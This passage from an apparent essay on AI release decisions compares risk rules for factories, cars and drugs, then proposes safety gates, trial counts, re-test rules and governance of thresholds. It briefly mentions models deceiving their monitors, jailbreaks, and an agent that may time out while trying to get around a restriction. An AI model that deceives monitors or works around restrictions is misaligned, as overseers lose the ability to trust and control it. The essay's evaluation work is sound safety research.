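The accident shows that tolerable risks still kill people, but it does not prove that the earlier calculation was wrong, because money spent on trains might have saved more lives elsewhere. In EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*, Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission that oversaw HSE, says that it was "not against risk". He described its work as trading off benefits, risks and costs.

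### What the three zones would mean for AI

OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk and Google's aim of balancing safety with innovation both resemble the duty in the middle zone. But neither company states a numerical limit on risk above which benefits and progress no longer count. Without one, a company can treat any risk as tolerable if reducing it would be expensive enough.

HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a similar number of victims in their definitions of catastrophic risk, but neither sets a maximum probability for such an event.

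An AI developer would find it hard to show that it met HSE's limit. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the required frequency directly would take about 15,000 years of operation without a disaster. Chemical engineers instead combine records of how often valves, pumps and alarms fail, and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a disaster. AI developers have no comparable records of how often models deceive their monitors or attackers find new jailbreaks.

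The limits also apply to a person's total risk from all hazards at a site, so engineers have to set a stricter target for each kind of accident. If ten equally serious hazards share a limit of 1 in 10,000, each can contribute only 1 in 100,000. An AI developer that set separate limits for hacking, weapons and loss of control would have to add them up to get the total risk.

HSE's zones can still be used when data is poor, though its numbers need to be treated with caution. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* lists guidance for inspectors on unusual work without established good practice and on sites where a disaster could happen, and advanced AI fits both descriptions. The operator still has to explain which precautions it considered and why it rejected some. An AI developer could do the same without an exact estimate of risk.

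### Stable products, accident records and independent regulators

All three systems deal with products or sites that change slowly. A car's rating normally remains valid for six or seven years, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* (2025) also allows a rating to extend to a variant whose test scores are within 10% of the original's and whose overall rating is at least as good. Makena's makers could finish a trial years after approval and still be testing the same drug. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer could easily replace an AI model before a confirmatory study of it was finished, so each substantial change would need at least some new testing.

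Car and drug testers can also compare their results with what happens to people. In 2010, Swedish researchers who matched Euro NCAP stars with crash records reported that people in five-star cars had a 68% lower risk of fatal injury than those in two-star cars. This gives some reason to think a higher rating means less danger, though buyers of safer cars may drive more carefully. AI companies could collect similar evidence about common accidents, such as deleted files or bad medical advice, but reliable statistics on a rare catastrophe would come too late to help.

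AI also lacks a regulator with the powers of the FDA, which decides whether a company may sell a drug, or HSE, whose inspectors can order dangerous work to stop. Euro NCAP has no such power, but it decides how many stars a car gets, independently of the manufacturer. An AI developer usually sets the threshold, judges the evidence and decides whether to release the system. This is the easiest of the three differences for governments to change, because it depends more on law than on better science. But an independent regulator can still be slow to respond to bad results, as the four-year delay in withdrawing Makena shows.

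## Designing a scoring scheme and a release rule

An AI developer can adopt much of what works for cars, drugs and factories without waiting for a regulator. The following procedure gives partial progress several uses but does not let it excuse a severe failure:

1. Name the harms that the system could cause, and decide which are severe.
2. Set a gate for each severe harm before testing.
3. Run enough trials for the upper confidence bound to fall below the limit.
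4. Treat missing evidence as failure.
5. Use graded scores to rank the systems that pass, track progress and direct work.
6. Publish the separate results beside any composite.
7. Check whether the decision would be the same with other weights.
8. Keep some tests hidden and have outsiders run them.
9. Decide in advance who may change a bar, and how.

### Harms and gates

The severity of an error depends on what people use the system for. Lonkar sorts errors in reading financial documents into five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical. A wrong date might belong in the middle one if it only affects a search index, but in the top one if it determines a filing deadline. A wrong drug dose matters more in an assistant for nurses than in one for novelists.

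A developer that starts from the tests it already has will overlook any harm those tests don't cover. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The developer needs to set aside time for an open-ended search before it completes its list of harms. This delays testing. People will also disagree about which harms are severe, but they can settle the disagreement more fairly before they know how the model scored.

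Each severe harm then gets its own gate, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset it. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on choosing AI models for robots, argues for applying gates before ranking. With invented numbers, suppose that any model that fails a gate has a risk of at least 10, the best model that passes has a risk of 4, and the ranking may pick a passing model up to 3 points riskier than that. Applying the gates first keeps the risk at or below 7. Choosing by benchmark score alone could lead to a risk of 10 or more, because the top scorer may have failed a gate.

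If the ranking could be wrong by 8 points, the guarantee would no longer hold, since the chosen model might have a risk of 12. If every candidate passes, the gates don't affect the choice. The paper's gates check whether a model suits a robot's sensors, but the argument also holds for safety if releasing a model that fails a gate is worse than releasing the second-best model that passes.

### Enough trials, and a reliable grader

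The limit determines how many trials are needed. By the 3/n rule, a limit of 1% requires about 300 independent trials without a failure, or 299 by the exact formula. A developer that can't run enough trials can't show that its model meets the limit, so it has to restrict the release, find another kind of evidence or wait.

Tests of dangerous abilities need enough trials too. Anterola and colleagues propose that all developers add safeguards if a model completes AISI's 32-step attack at least once within a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). If a model completes 5% of its attempts, a ten-run test would have a 60% chance of seeing no completions. Testers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and each long run takes time and computing power.

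Some trials produce no usable result. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, sent 84 test requests to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 840 requests produced 794 answers, but the automated graders successfully judged only 375 of them. Two of the ten models had no judged answers in at least one area of danger.

Ignoring such gaps can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an agent completes 285 of 300 trials without a failure and times out in the other 15. If testers leave out the timeouts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, but if they count them as failures, the observed rate is 5%. The second figure may be too high, but the agent may have timed out because it was trying to get around a restriction. Lonkar counts a missing critical item as an error. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, likewise treat unclear evidence as absent when they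 decide whether a claim about deployment is justified.

The drawback is that a sound system can fail because of faulty test equipment. To limit this, the developer can specify beforehand which technical faults allow testers to repeat a trial. In a test of dangerous abilities, a crashed run should not count as proof that the model lacks the ability.

The grader can also miss the failures that matter. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, had an AI model grade 54 answers and compared its grades with his own. Agreement ranged from 67% to 98%, depending on what the model was judging, but the model never matched his labels on the answers he had marked as risky. On safety risk, a grader that gave every answer the most common label would have agreed with him more often. The pilot had only 18 test items and one person's provisional labels, so it does not show how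 often AI graders fail. Developers should still check a grader on known failures, because high overall agreement can come from the many easy cases.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends simple mechanical checks for strict rules, such as never disclosing a password, and AI graders for scores on a scale. Mechanical checks work well for passwords, but they can't judge whether advice to a suicidal person is safe.

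### Uses for graded scores

Once several versions have passed every gate, the developer can use a composite score to help choose between them. Engineers can also use it to check whether a repair is working and to see where more effort would help most. The score may mostly measure something other than safety, though managers may be tempted to use it as a safety measure.

Eslamimehr uses a composite with four parts. Handling unsafe requests safely has a weight of 45%, helpfulness on harmless requests 25%, and avoiding needless refusals and directing users to safe alternatives 15% each. Harmful answers were rare for all the models he tested, and the models differed mostly in helpfulness and in how well they redirected users, so the composite would mainly rank them on those two qualities. That ranking is reasonable for models that have already passed the gates, but customers could easily misread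 it as a ranking of how dangerous the models are.

Publishing the separate results prevents this confusion. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also advises against averaging stress tests with ordinary ones. If a model behaves safely in 99% of 900 ordinary tests and 60% of 100 attacks, the combined figure of about 95% describes neither situation, and the developer could raise it just by adding more ordinary tests. Publishing detailed results can, however, help attackers find weak spots. The survey suggests releasing totals and edited records while withholding the prompts that succeeded.

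Eslamimehr requires checking the score with other weights, because the chosen weights express a policy rather than a universal moral order. Before anyone sees the results, the developer can ask several reviewers for weights they would accept, and later recalculate the score with each set. If the release decision changes depending on the set, the composite cannot settle it, and the reviewers have to debate the separate results. This takes longer, but without the check, whoever chose the weights would have made the decision without anyone noticing.

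Hidden tests reduce the chance that a developer has trained its model on the questions. An outside group should hold and run them, since a developer's own staff may be under pressure to share them. However, secrecy makes mistakes in the questions harder to find, so a model might fail because of a badly worded one. The testers can publish some old questions after each release and replace them with new ones. They also need access to the final system with its safeguards, and enough time before launch to report a problem.

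### The model that scored 40

The hypothetical model introduced earlier scored 98, 96, 95 and 40 on four safety measures, with a bar of 80. Suppose the three measures with high scores cover fairly serious harms, so the developer has set a gate at 80 for each. With 100 independent trials per measure, even the score of 95 passes, because five failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10%, well below the 20% that the gate allows.

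**If the measure at 40 concerns a severe harm**, such as help with making a biological weapon, the developer must not release the model, regardless of the other three scores and the average of 82.3. A bar of 80 would be far too low for this harm, because it would permit a dangerous answer to one request in five. The developer should focus its work on this measure and record any progress. A rise from 40 to 60 could justify more staff or an earlier re-test, but not a release. Before a restricted release, the model would have to pass a separate gate for this harm.

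**If it concerns a minor harm**, such as mildly rude replies, the developer can release the model, because rudeness has no gate and the model has passed the gates for the three more serious harms. The developer should publish the score of 40 as a known fault and try to improve it. It should also estimate how often users will encounter the fault, because a minor harm can add up if it affects millions of people.

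If the developer uses the composite as an additional condition, it has to check the weights. If the weak measure has a weight of w and the others share the rest equally, the score is:

96.3 − 56.3w

The model's score falls below 80 once w exceeds about 0.29. For a minor harm, most reviewers would choose a weight below 0.25, and at 0.10 the score is 90.7, so no reasonable change in the weights would reverse the decision to release. For a severe harm, no weight would be appropriate, because the gate determines whether the model can be released.

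The score of 40 leads to opposite decisions depending on how the developer classified the harm. A developer that has seen the score has a strong motive to call the harm minor, so it must settle the classification before testing.

Some failures lie between these cases because a person can catch them before they do damage. Lonkar gives a rule for when human review is worth its cost:

review if q < 1 − r − c/L

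Suppose an error costs $10,000 (L), a review costs $20 (c) and an error remains in 0.1% of reviewed cases (r). Then people should check every result whose probability of being right (q) is below 99.7%. A system that isn't safe enough to act alone could be used this way, but the developer would have to test the reviewers too, since they may miss errors or introduce new ones.

### Many gates reject sound systems

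Strict gates have a serious drawback. Suppose a model has to pass 20 gates, and each wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a sound model fails at least one gate is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Nearly two-thirds of sound models would be held back. That share would be lower if the errors tended to occur together, and only 5% if they always did. When sound models are held back, people go without a useful product or keep using a more dangerous one. Staff who see good models fail repeatedly will also lose respect for the gates and look for ways around them.

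One remedy is to use fewer gates. With five, the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound model falls to 23%. A developer should therefore keep gates only for severe harms and treat the other measures as graded information. It should not remove a severe-harm gate to let a model pass, because the gate exists to block models that fail it.

Larger samples are the better remedy. The table assumes that each harm has a failure-rate limit of 1% and that a sound model's true rate is 0.2%. In every row, a model whose true rate is 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing a gate.

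| Trials per gate | Failures allowed | Chance that a sound model passes one gate | Chance that it passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | Almost none |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 0.4% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 66% |
| 1,568 | 9 | 99.8% | 97% |

With only 299 trials, a single chance failure can block a sound model, and 20 such gates would block almost every sound model. With about five times as many trials, nearly all sound models pass under an equally strict limit. The extra testing takes little effort for simple questions but a lot for simulated attacks that last hours.

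If the developer only needs to decide whether to release, adding gates does not require a stricter confidence level for each one. A model that exceeds the limit for one harm has at most a 5% chance of passing that gate, so its chance of passing all 20 is also at most 5%. The developer needs the stricter individual bounds described earlier only if it wants to claim with 95% confidence that all its published bounds are correct.

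### Re-tests

A company whose model has narrowly failed will probably want to test it again. Suppose an unsound model has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the developer may try five times and needs to pass only once, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

After 14 tries it is more than half. But a ban on re-tests would block sound models that failed by chance and leave developers no way to show that a repair had worked. The developer can allow re-tests if it sets the rules beforehand.

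For an unchanged model, testers should add the new trials to the old ones instead of starting again, but they need to plan for this because a second stage gives the model another chance to pass. Suppose a model passes if it has no failures in 299 trials, and a model with exactly one failure continues to 473 trials in total and passes if it has no more. Each stage alone would give a model with a 1% failure rate at most a 5% chance of passing, but together they give it a 7.6% chance. To keep the chance at or below 5%, testers have to make one or both stages slightly stricter.

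A repaired model needs a test on new questions, since the old failures may have guided the repair. If the repairs don't work, each further attempt still adds to the chance of a wrong pass, so the developer should set a maximum number of attempts and divide the permitted error between them. With five attempts and a 1% chance of a wrong pass on each, the total chance stays just below 5%. If the limit on the failure rate is 1%, each attempt then requires 459 trials without a failure, compared with 299 for a single attempt with a 5% chance of a wrong pass.

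Testers may repeat a faulty test, but someone outside the model's team should first confirm the fault. Testers should then correct and repeat all the affected questions, including those the model passed, because repeating only the failed ones can raise the score but not lower it. The developer should also publish the number of attempts, because a pass on the fifth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

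### Who may change a bar

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a bar, such as a new kind of attack or a test that has become too easy. They need a process that allows this without letting a company rescue a particular model. Four rules would prevent most abuse:

- The person responsible for the launch may propose a change but not approve it.
- A stricter bar can apply immediately, but a looser one applies only to models whose testing has not begun.
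- The developer publishes the old bar, the new one and the reason for the change, and reports the next model's results against both.
- Reclassifying a severe harm as minor, dropping a test or reducing a weight counts as loosening a bar.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They explain that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a lowered standard.

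Eslamimehr proposes a digitally signed record for each release. It would list the tests, limits, unresolved problems, access restrictions, monitoring, and plans for withdrawing the model, and would state who approved the release and when the approval expires. The signature would make later changes detectable. The expiry date is meant to make the developer review the evidence again, though a company could renew its approval without much thought.

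Under these rules, if a developer discovers during testing that a limit is far stricter than the harm justifies, it still has to withhold a sound model until it can test a new version under the revised limit. An independent body could grant exceptions, but it should publish them, and it should not accept improvement since the last version as a reason.

### Designs on paper and in practice

Several proposed schemes contain parts of this procedure. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* combines mandatory gates with diagnostic metrics in three stages. An agent is first tested on known incidents and must not repeat the most important mistakes. It then faces simulated attacks and unusual situations, where it must keep catastrophic events below a set rate and cause no serious leaks. In the last stage, it handles a small share of real work, or sees real requests without being able to act on them, and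 the developer withdraws it automatically if it breaks a rule. Speed, cost and users' opinions are diagnostic metrics, which engineers try to improve only within the limits set by the gates.

Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule. They grade each necessary kind of evidence for a claim as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the claim gets the lowest of these grades. For example, testers of an agent that completes tasks on simulated websites may have strong evidence that they recorded its actions well and could repeat them. But the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts is graded "absent" if nobody has shown that the protections would work with those accounts. The developer can still make the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks in the simulation.

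Under this rule, only improving the weakest part can raise the grade, so assessors can see where more evidence would help. They must not drop a kind of evidence because its grade is inconvenient, but they still have to judge which kinds are necessary. The grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strong grades for every part would not prove that the parts together make a sufficient case.

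*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) assesses companies' safety policies instead of their models. It has seven criteria, including how credible a policy is and whether it allows for safety margins and failed safeguards. Assessors grade each criterion from A to F. They can use a survey, an audit with access to confidential information, or a Delphi study, in which experts give grades, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. The rubric gives no criterion more weight than another, although according to the paper they are unlikely to be equally important.

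| Proposal | What it assesses | How it treats a serious weakness | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates with diagnostic metrics (*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*) | An AI agent | Failing a mandatory gate blocks release | Recommended in a survey, which did not test the whole scheme |
| Gates on upper confidence bounds (Lonkar) | A system that reads financial documents | Exceeding one limit rules out automatic use | Theory only |
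| Safety limits before other goals (Eslamimehr) | A system's release and its individual answers | Usefulness cannot make up for exceeding a limit | Formal checks of simplified designs, and a test of ten models' answers |
| Weakest-link rule (Singh and colleagues) | Evidence for a claim about deployment | The weakest evidence caps the claim | Four worked examples without new experiments |
| A to F rubric (*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*) | A company's safety policy | A poor grade has no effect on release | Proposed without being applied |
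| 65 weighted criteria (Stelling and colleagues) | A company's safety policy | A low score has no effect on release | Applied to twelve companies |

Eslamimehr tested how the models answered requests, not whether his release rule would lead to better decisions. Of the rules in regular use, Euro NCAP's star rating for cars is the closest to a weakest-link rule, though it lets a high score in one area make up slightly for a low score in another.

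AI companies have mostly used preset thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. Anterola and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a case where this worked. In April 2026 OpenAI classified the model as High for hacking, added safeguards, started a programme for trusted users and published the results against criteria it had set beforehand. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulated attack that month, but it triggered no such process because Anthropic had no threshold for hacking. The comparison shows that a threshold can make a company's response more predictable, but not that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which is the harder part of a release decision.

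Grading company policies is the most developed of these methods in practice. A good policy does not make a particular model safe, but grading can show which parts of a release rule companies could adopt soon. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between typical and best practice in governance, which covers who decides, who checks and what the company publishes. The median company scored 20%, while one that combined the best existing practices would score 75%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the figures were 17% and 39%. Companies could therefore improve their rules about who may approve a release or change a threshold by copying one another, but better ways of measuring risk will need more research.
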